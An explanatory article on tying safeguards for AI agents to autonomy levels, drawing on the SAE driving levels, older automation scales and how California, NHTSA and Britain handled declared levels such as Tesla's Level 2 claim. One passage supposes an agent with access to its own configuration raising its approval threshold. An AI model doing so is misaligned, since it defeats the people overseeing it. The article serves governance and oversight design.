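# Autonomy levels for AI agents as triggers for precaution

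## What it means for an autonomy level to trigger precaution

An autonomy level is a rank on a scale of how far an AI agent acts without human involvement. An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that uses tools to pursue a goal, such as repairing a program or settling a customer's complaint. Most scales have five or six ranks, from one where a person directs or approves every step to one where the agent works alone and people at most watch. Researchers and companies have proposed tying safeguards to these ranks, so that moving an agent up the scale requires an added control, such as an outside audit. Many of these proposals borrow from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts driving systems into six levels. The approach appeals partly because a company can usually say who has to approve its agent's actions, but can seldom say how likely the agent is to do harm.

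### How an agent produces an action

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of the meaning, so a system that needs approval for every step would hardly count as an agent, and the lowest levels of an autonomy scale would contain no agents. A definition based on tools and goals avoids this problem because it does not specify how much humans are involved.

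Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customers' messages and issues refunds. Its language model takes in and produces text but cannot move money by itself. Its tools are functions that other software runs, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends a payment. Its orchestration code is the ordinary program that passes inputs to the model, runs the tools and determines when the model stops.

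A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The orchestration code sends the model this message, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, here the order look-up and the order number. The code runs the look-up and sends the result to the model, which returns a second call, to the payment tool, for $38. The code then either runs the payment at once or holds the call until an employee approves it, depending on the product's approval setting, which specifies the actions that must wait for a human. Once the payment has gone through, the model drafts a reply to the customer and the code ends the run.

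The shop can keep the model and the tools exactly as they are and choose among four approval settings:

| Approval setting | A $38 refund | A $450 refund |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each refund | Waits for an employee | Waits for an employee |
| An employee approves a batch each night | Waits for the nightly list | Waits for the nightly list |
| Only refunds above $200 need approval | Goes out at once | Waits for an employee |
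| An employee only reads the log | Goes out at once | Goes out at once |

The model may produce the same payment call in all four cases. The cases differ only in a line or two of configuration and in how the employee spends the working day. The rows are less firmly ordered by autonomy than they seem. In a furniture shop where nearly every refund exceeds $200, the third setting would show an employee nearly every refund one at a time, which may well mean closer scrutiny than skimming a long list at the end of a shift.

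### Autonomy, capability, permission and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also holds the model and tools fixed while varying the human's part. It takes one research-assistant agent and one request through five levels, each named for a role that the user plays. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. The "user" can be another AI system, so an agent that checks every step with a second agent would rank low on this scale even if no person took part. A scale of *human* involvement would put the same agent near the top.

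Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability, which is what an agent can do regardless of what its owner permits. An agent that scores well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker agent can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. The refund agent, for example, is equally skilled at judging complaints under all four settings.

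The separation between autonomy and capability has limits, as Feng and colleagues partly concede when they write that capabilities may influence autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, treats capability as a ceiling on autonomy. Reviewers first assess what an agent is technically able to do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could be given. They then decide how much of that autonomy to authorise, based on the possible damage and how easily someone could undo it. A company can therefore always give an agent less autonomy than its capability allows, but can't sensibly give it more.

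Other authors define autonomy itself as a kind of capability. Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. The choice of definition matters when a safeguard depends on the autonomy level. If autonomy is a capacity, a better model can move the refund agent across a boundary even though an employee still approves every payment. If it is a design decision, the agent crosses the boundary only when somebody changes the setting.

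Some of the confusion arises because "autonomy" has two everyday senses, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room without help is self-sufficient. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little of it because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. Under the first approval setting, the refund agent is highly self-sufficient because it does all the reading, checking and calculating, but it can't send any money on its own initiative.

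A permission is narrower than an autonomy level and covers a particular action or tool that an agent may use. Two copies of the refund agent could both run on the log-only setting, where nobody approves their actions, but have different permissions. If one may only issue refunds while the other may also change the bank details in a customer's account, their autonomy is equal, but the second can do a kind of damage that the first can't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controlling permissions directly through least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its current task requires, with explicit reauthorisation for anything outside that scope. An operator can apply this rule at any level of autonomy.

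Zheng and colleagues use the language of permission more broadly, for the degree of autonomy that an organisation authorises. They compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job alone but still have to seek approval first, or may have authority only within a limited scope. Having to seek approval works like an approval setting, while the limited scope works like a permission in the narrow sense, and a company can tighten either without changing the other.

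Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. According to Feng and colleagues, it depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. In their example, an agent that can use a calculator but cannot browse the web has low agency. It still has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application, processing calculations without user supervision. An agent with many tools that often stops to ask for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

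### From precaution to a trigger

The precautionary principle holds that people should act against a serious threat before science has settled whether the harm will occur. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. A stronger version, from the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for the measures outright and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

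Most formulations of the precautionary principle combine uncertainty, harm and action, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, but they differ over how grave the harm must be or how much evidence is needed to trigger precaution. Critics complain that the principle is too vague to guide anyone. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes a similar complaint in a separate debate over precautions for AI systems that might be sentient. Precaution there requires a probability threshold, and people can't confidently apply the principle if they can't confidently say which side of the threshold a system falls on.

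Autonomy levels let a regulator or company decide on precautions for the refund agent by checking whether a human approves its payments, instead of estimating how likely it is to pay out money wrongly. This makes the threshold much easier to apply, but it assumes that agents with less human involvement need more care. Autonomy levels may also help meet a legal requirement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, quotes a public-health test under which the precautionary principle justifies restrictions despite inconclusive studies, provided that the restrictions are "non-discriminatory and objective". A level could meet that condition only if different assessors put the same agent at the same level.

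A trigger is a condition that, once met, makes a further safeguard compulsory. A scheme that builds triggers out of autonomy has four parts:

- a scale of autonomy levels;
- a boundary on the scale at which requirements change, or checkpoint;
- a way of assigning agents to levels, which yields either a declared level, the one that the developer or deployer says the agent has, or a measured level, which someone infers from its code, from tests or from records of its use;
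- a safeguard that follows once an agent crosses the checkpoint.

The online shop could set up a small scheme of its own, with the four approval settings as its scale and a checkpoint between the $200 threshold and the log-only setting. The manager declares which setting is in force, and beyond the checkpoint an outside accountant must examine a sample of refunds each month. Suppose an employee, tired of interruptions, raises the threshold from $200 to $10,000. Almost no refunds now need human approval, but the declared level hasn't changed, so the accountant's checks don't begin. The scheme has failed at its third part, the assignment, even though the scale, the checkpoint and the safeguard are intact.

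The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) by Liu, Saxena and Asthana is a published example with all four parts. The Responsible AI Institute designed it for organisations that build agents in-house. It uses the five-level autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, treating levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. The level is declared, since the person filling in the assessment selects it. The safeguards are documentation and audit logs for low risk, a kill switch and closer monitoring for medium, and third-party validation for high.

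Autonomy affects an agent's tier less in this framework than the list of levels suggests. Liu and colleagues also have the assessor score twelve dimensions of risk from one to three. A three on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, as does autonomy level 5, while levels 3 and 4 raise the tier only in borderline cases. One of the twelve dimensions is the agent's authority to act, and full authority to execute transactions scores a three. An assessor who judged that the payment tool gives the refund agent such authority would put it in the top tier under every approval setting, even if an employee had to approve each refund.

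### The first scales of automation

Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Fully autonomous undersea robots were not yet feasible, and the two engineers wanted some of the benefits of automation without them. Their report listed ten levels, which later authors condensed and copied many times.

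At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it must then inform the human, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human.

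The refund agent fits this list badly. It is at level 5 whether a person approves each refund or a nightly batch, since every payment still waits for consent. With the $200 threshold, it is at level 5 for large refunds and level 7 or 8 for small ones. Johnson and colleagues point to the reason, which is that the list's original title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step" and later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems and teams. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". An agent that handles hundreds of complaints takes many steps, and anyone who gives it one number has to decide which steps count.

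*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a partial remedy. It was written to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. The model rates each stage of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The refund agent's four settings differ only at the deciding stage, where some of them involve an employee. In all four, software gathers the complaint and the order record, works out what the shop owes and sends the money.

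Johnson and colleagues ask whether a machine that supplies options has less autonomy than one that picks among them, if it can filter the options and the human has no other way to learn what they were. An employee who approves refunds from an AI agent's summaries is in much the same position as that human. If a summary leaves out that the customer has already had a refund for the same kettle, the employee will probably approve a second one.

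## How the SAE driving levels work

Older scales of automation had problems because they used one number to cover many different decisions. SAE J3016 covers only one activity, driving on public roads, and defines its levels by who performs each part of it. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, first published the standard in January 2014. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth at the top. It prepared the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

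### Four questions and six levels

The levels concern the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching for and reacting to hazards, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a car would not gain a level by choosing its own destinations. The level depends on the answers to four questions.

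- Who steers and controls the speed? A system counts only if it does this on a sustained basis and responds to events as they come. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so it doesn't count. Nor does conventional cruise control, which holds its speed whatever the car in front does.
- Who watches the road and responds? This covers detecting and recognising other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, and reacting to them.
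- Who is the fallback? When the system fails or reaches its limits, someone or something must either carry on driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.
- Does the system work only in a limited operating domain, such as freeways in fair weather?

SAE International counts five criteria, because it asks separately whether the system handles one of steering and speed or both at once. The answers produce six levels:

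| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
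| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. A feature that also keeps the car in its lane is Level 2. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature does all the driving on a congested freeway, but if it reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over. If a Level 4 taxi designed for a city centre has a fault there, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 3 feature may be able to park itself in some circumstances, but a Level 4 feature must be able to do so whenever necessary. A Level 5 system isn't limited to particular places or conditions, so it can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. It may still pull over and wait during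 a white-out snowstorm, which a human couldn't drive through either.

### Why the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most

A person is driving up to Level 2, however much the car helps, and the system is driving from Level 3 up. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". SAE's public chart uses blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that don't, a distinction the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking calls key.

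A Level 3 user must be ready to drive but does not have to watch the road. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. The user must respond to an alert or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. After an alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Level 3 lacks a check that Level 2 has, where the driver is watching the road and can catch a mistake that the system has failed to detect.

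Features at Levels 3 and 4 must also enforce the limits of their own operating domain, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 the driver decides when to use the feature. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, which proposes grades for software that AI can rewrite, Tan (2026) considers judging whether the system is within its limits harder than driving. Tan adds that handing control back to a human proved so awkward that Level 4 became an easier target than Level 3.

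The next step, to Level 4, removes the last person who has to act, but it is less important than the step to Level 3, when the user stops supervising.

### What the levels do and don't claim

SAE International describes J3016 as a classification that "imposes no requirements", and warns against calling a feature unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. Any duties attached to a level must come from other sources, such as the driving laws that later relied on the levels. J3016 therefore provides a scale for triggers and a way to assign levels, but it doesn't set any checkpoints or safeguards.

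The levels apply to individual features, and one car can have several features at different levels. A car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment is the level of the feature engaged. By the same logic, the level of the online shop's refund agent depends on which approval setting is on.

The system's design determines a person's role, even if the person doesn't perform it. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback. The level therefore doesn't show whether people are doing their part. If the shop's employee approved every refund without reading it, a level of this kind would not change.

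The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could verify a level, and the answers to the questions that determine it "cannot be empirically derived". A prototype robotaxi, for example, is Level 4 if the manufacturer intends the finished product to run without a safety driver. Someone watching its road tests could mistake it for Level 2, because a safety driver supervises it and intervenes if necessary. Similarly, a Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets one road it can't handle.

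Evidence can still contradict a declared level. SAE International accepts that a feature does not meet the definition of Level 4 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to take over, so an outsider who learned of such an arrangement could show that a Level 4 declaration was wrong. Such arrangements are hard to discover because the manufacturer holds most of the relevant records. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and operating domain together as the developer's promise to the public. J3016 makes nobody responsible for enforcing that promise, and the technology news site The Next Web (2021) complained that companies could interpret the levels however they pleased.

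SAE International also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. For example, driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much more advanced technology. The definitions do not allow fractions such as 2.5 or the "Level 2+" label that The Next Web criticised.

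Calling the levels "nominal" slightly overstates the case. The criteria accumulate, so a higher level gives the system at least as much of the driving as a lower one, but a higher level isn't necessarily better or more dangerous. Tan calls Level 2 the worst configuration, because drivers grow less vigilant as the automation improves but still have to catch its failures. Tan gives no data for this ranking. If it is right, a scheme that applied precautions only at Level 3 and above would miss the level that most needs them.

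### Translating the elements to software agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure the autonomy of AI agents, and suggested adapting the SAE scale. However, SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication. In its view, even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they follow algorithms and users' commands.

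The elements of the scale carry over more easily than the word. For the refund agent they might look like this:

| Element | Driving system | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Turns the wheel, brakes, accelerates | Calls the order look-up and payment tools |
| Watching and responding | Sees a pedestrian and brakes | Notices a suspicious claim and holds the refund |
| Fallback | User takes over, or the car parks itself | Employee takes over, or the code halts the run and undoes what it can |
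| Operating domain | Freeways, fair weather, low speed | The shop's own orders, up to a set amount |
| Choices outside the scale | Where to go | What the refund policy is |

The comparison works this well because the shop has given its agent one narrow job. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that applies driving levels to AI agents, acknowledges that vehicles have a narrower scope and a physical body, while agents take on open-ended tasks. Suppose the shop told a more general agent to reduce the cost of returns. The agent could rewrite misleading product descriptions, change the packaging supplier or make refunds harder to get. Choosing among these resembles choosing a destination, which J3016 leaves out of the driving task. Tan wants humans to keep deciding the purpose for software too, but an open-ended instruction gives the agent part of that choice,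 and a scale copied from J3016 wouldn't account for it.

J3016 also has no counterpart to approval, which distinguishes the refund agent's settings. A driver supervises a car that is already moving and corrects it when necessary, since nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in advance. Software can often wait for approval. Holding a refund overnight mildly inconveniences the customer, whereas a Level 3 user may have only seconds to respond. An agent's designers can therefore require a human check before an action with little disruption, and they need levels that describe such checks.

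The SAE levels and the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also differ in how they count requests for advice. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how J3016 began as shared terminology and later came to cover remote assistance centres. If a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The car stays at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. On the agent scale, an agent that regularly consults its user belongs in the middle, at level 3.

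An agent's operating domain is harder to describe than a car's. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes such domains for AI systems in general, and finds that nobody had extended the idea beyond automotive attributes such as roads and weather. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies 52 candidate use cases in finance alone, in a list it calls preliminary, and defines a domain partly by the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. An agent should halt, refuse or escalate when it is outside its assessed domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to handle margin calls, a broker's demands for more collateral. Leaving the domain is also harder for an agent to detect than for a car, which can sense rain directly. An agent often has to infer from text whether a request is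 outside its domain, and whoever wrote the text may be trying to mislead it.

Fallback is harder still. Even for vehicles, a stop isn't always safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state because the remaining risk may be unacceptable. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the minimal risk condition to agents built on language models, but its example is a robot in a hospital corridor, which can stop much as a car does. For purely digital systems, Tan's equivalent is a verified non-AI version of the program, kept in reserve. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses rollback, the return to an earlier stable state. Neither is much help once an action has effects outside the system. If the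 refund agent halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay the customer again, and restoring the shop's database won't reverse the payment.

The AAM/5C model also defines its levels partly by how critical the system's acts are. Level 3 systems carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, but systems do not carry out highly critical ones until Level 4. J3016 has no such criterion, so a shuttle and a truck can both be Level 4 even if one could do much more damage. Including criticality makes the levels more useful as triggers for precaution, but they no longer measure only the division of work between human and machine.

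The driving levels also don't cover who may change the software. Tan points out that a deployed automated car runs a fixed program, which its developers improve by collecting data from the fleet, testing revisions and sending out updates. But an agent with access to its own configuration could raise the refund threshold itself. Tan therefore grades systems by their authority to revise their own workings.

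J3016 assigns roles to users, but an agent may also affect people who have no role in running it. In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) give the example of a coding agent that assists senior engineers while competing with junior developers. They see the same pattern in driving, where an automated car helps its passenger but takes work from a taxi driver.

The timing of harm is a sharper difference. A crash happens during a trip, when a driver or the system can still brake or pull over. Harm from an agent may appear only after its run has ended. Interface points to harms such as misinformation that people can observe only over time or at scale, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes the gradual loss of human skills. Even simple errors can surface late. If a shop's agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier, the shop may not find out until the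 supplier asks about the missing payment a month later.

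## What happened when driving laws relied on declared levels

J3016 imposes no requirements, but lawmakers have used its levels to decide which vehicles need a permit and which crashes a company must report. California and the federal road-safety regulator both put the main boundary between Level 2 and Level 3. Because the manufacturer assigns the level, a company could try to avoid the stricter rules by declaring its system Level 2.

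California passed its law in 2012, before the standard existed. The law had the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulate autonomous vehicles, meaning those with technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The DMV later wrote the SAE levels into its regulations. Testing a Level 3, 4 or 5 system on a public road then required a permit, while using a Level 2 feature did not. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) justifies relying on J3016 by calling it the leading standards document for driving automation.

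### Uber, Tesla and the person in the driver's seat

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars it called self-driving, each with an employee in the driver's seat. The company had no testing permit. It argued that the law covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, which its cars could not. It compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that owners used without a permit. The California DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars about a week later. Uber moved its cars to Arizona and obtained a California permit in 2017.

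The statute's wording supported Uber's reading, since a system that needs constant monitoring can't, in the ordinary sense, drive without it. But the same statute requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car. If monitoring exempted a car from the law, the rules for test drivers would apply to no cars. Bryant Walker Smith first made this objection against Uber in 2016. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) repeats it and concludes that the law must cover unfinished systems. On this view, a prototype already has the capability to drive without a monitor but can't yet do so safely, so the developer puts a person in the seat.

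However, a test based on capability alone could also cover an ordinary Level 2 car, which may continue along a freeway for some time if its driver looks away. Smith accepts that a supervised prototype works much like driver assistance, and therefore also considers the developer's purpose. The *functional* level is what the developer assumes the system can achieve now, and the *aspirational* level is what the developer hopes it will achieve eventually. In 2016 Smith treated Uber and Tesla differently because Uber had its cars on the road to develop and demonstrate an automated system, while Tesla's customers mostly used their cars for transport and Tesla did not then call Autopilot self-driving.

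By 2020 Tesla was testing a feature called "Full Self-Driving" with selected customers and charging $10,000 for the option. The DMV had been asking about the technology since late 2019. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, Tesla replied in November 2020 that the test version could not recognise or respond to such things as emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and bad weather. In December it added that even the finished feature "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature".

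Tesla had a better case than Uber. By then, the DMV's regulations excluded cars whose driver-assistance features, alone or together, could not perform the whole driving task, and Tesla's list of failures suggested that its feature couldn't. Tesla also denied that it was aiming for a higher level with this feature, a claim Uber could hardly have made.

Smith agreed that the feature functioned as Level 2 but did not accept that Tesla was aiming no higher. Tesla had named the feature for a more ambitious goal and labeled it "beta" to indicate that it was still in development. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had defended the public release by saying that the company could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. Tesla also told the customers it chose to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, which is close to the statute's description of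 a test driver. The statute allows a manufacturer to designate people other than employees as test drivers.

Smith's argument is convincing for Uber, which was openly developing a self-driving car. For Tesla, it depends on which of the company's statements reflects its purpose. Axios noted that Musk was telling investors the technology would turn Teslas into robotaxis while the company's lawyers were telling the DMV it would stay at Level 2. J3016 supports Smith because it classifies a prototype by the intended product, but the edition that the DMV's regulations cited at the time did not yet include a warning against treating supervised prototypes as driver assistance.

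### The ruling on Tesla's marketing

The DMV did act against Tesla, but over its advertising. From May 2021 the company had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, and described a system "designed" to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's conclusion that the two terms were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

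The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed its other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

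The decision did not settle whether Tesla should have had a testing permit. It was consistent with the Level 2 declaration, because the California DMV maintained that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't. The DMV treated the claim that the system was designed to need no driver as false advertising. On Smith's reasoning, the same claim would be evidence that Tesla was developing an automated system and needed a permit. A company can therefore gain from declaring a low level to its regulator while suggesting a high one to its customers, and advertising law deals only with what it tells customers.

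The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat has to do. The group, whose members make nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, welcomed SAE's redrawn public chart and asked for further clarification, including possible changes to J3016.

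Philip Koopman, who works on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that more explanation won't help. His Streetsblog opinion piece, *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, criticises a survey in which the research company J.D. Power and two partners tested drivers on the meaning of "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Answers that matched Level 4 or Level 5 were counted as correct. But J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" and warns against calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated", so one of the two accepted answers was wrong under the standard the survey used. Koopman asks what chance ordinary drivers have if specialists make such mistakes. He proposes categories based on what the person in the car is responsible for.

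Koopman also criticizes a "level two loophole". A company testing a Level 3, 4 or 5 system can try to avoid oversight by "simply claiming that they are only Level 2", arguing that a person is supervising the car. The loophole closed for Uber within days because the regulator rejected the company's reading of the rules. Tesla's Level 2 declaration lasted longer, partly because it also covered the finished product.

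### California's permits today

Uber's 2016 argument would fail under the rules California adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. Having someone monitor the car and take over when it fails does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle.

The California DMV may also use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle's features reach Level 3 or above, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators and media sources. The manufacturer's declaration is now only part of the evidence, but the DMV still has to infer a design goal if the manufacturer denies having one. The definition also leaves a little room for dispute because another sentence in it still refers to a vehicle that "is capable of" operating without monitoring.

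A manufacturer above the boundary must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

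The level therefore determines whether a vehicle enters the permit system, but much of what happens next depends on other facts, such as its weight, its operating domain and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. A company with a driverless testing permit needs approval to change the vehicle's SAE level. The DMV's Initial Statement of Reasons lists other changes that also need approval, including a new type of road, a new area, different hours of operation and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed. Any of these changes can make a Level 4 car riskier without changing its level.

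### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same boundary for a different purpose. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a crash still counts if the system switched off just before impact.

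| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, transport to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck, or an air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

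NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends the mature version to be one, with or without a safety operator. Unlike California's permit rules, the order imposes some duties on Level 2 systems, so a company can't avoid reporting altogether by declaring that level. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Declaring a low level still reduces a company's crash reporting duties somewhat, and the 2025 amendment reduced them further. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash when towing is its only reportable result. If Tan is right that Level 2 is the worst configuration, regulators need more data about it.

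The companies classify their own systems. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and sometimes the reverse. A desire for lighter duties can't explain errors in both directions, so some were probably honest mistakes. The errors still put crashes in the wrong category, and NHTSA has been working with the companies to correct them.

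The federal data also group Levels 3 to 5 together. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to record the exact level in use because Levels 3 and 4 function very differently. For a study of Level 4 vehicles, IIHS discarded a quarter of the records it examined, for reasons such as a person driving at the time. It judged 78 percent of the remaining crashes less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police. Companies report many minor crashes at Levels 3 to 5 that they would not have to report at Level 2, so comparing the raw data for the two categories would make automated driving systems look worse than they are.

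### Britain's legal test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that pass a "self-driving test", which does not use SAE levels. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

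The Act grew out of a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, published in January 2022. The Commissions found the SAE levels useful for discussing technology but unsuitable as legal categories. The law has to determine who is responsible for a collision or a speeding offence, which requires a single threshold between driving and not driving. Level 3 doesn't provide one because its systems depend on a person to different extents, and only some could meet the Commissions' conditions for self-driving. The Commissions were willing to treat a system as self-driving even if it sometimes asked a person to take over, provided that the request was clear and left enough time, and that the vehicle reduced the risk of a crash if nobody responded.

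The British test still includes intention, so the Act must also establish what a maker is aiming for. But it adds a judgement about safety, which J3016 leaves out, and gives the decision to a public authority. While an authorised feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the vehicle drives. Without authorisation, that person remains the driver. A maker that wants to sell a car whose owner can stop watching the road therefore has a reason to seek authorisation and accept the scrutiny it involves. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

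However, a prototype does not need authorisation as a self-driving vehicle if a safety driver is monitoring it. Uber's cars would have fallen outside the British test for much the same reason Uber gave in California. Britain regulates such trials through its ordinary driving laws and a code of practice.

### What carries over to AI agents

The same incentive to declare a low level would exist for AI agents. Suppose a law required an outside audit of any agent that makes payments without human approval. The online shop could avoid the audit by having an employee click through the nightly list of refunds and declaring the agent supervised. A developer could also describe an agent as a trial version under human observation, as Uber did with its cars. A rule for agents would need to state whether the presence of an observer changes an agent's classification, as California's rule now does for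 cars. It could also impose lighter duties just below the boundary, which would reduce the incentive to stay below it.

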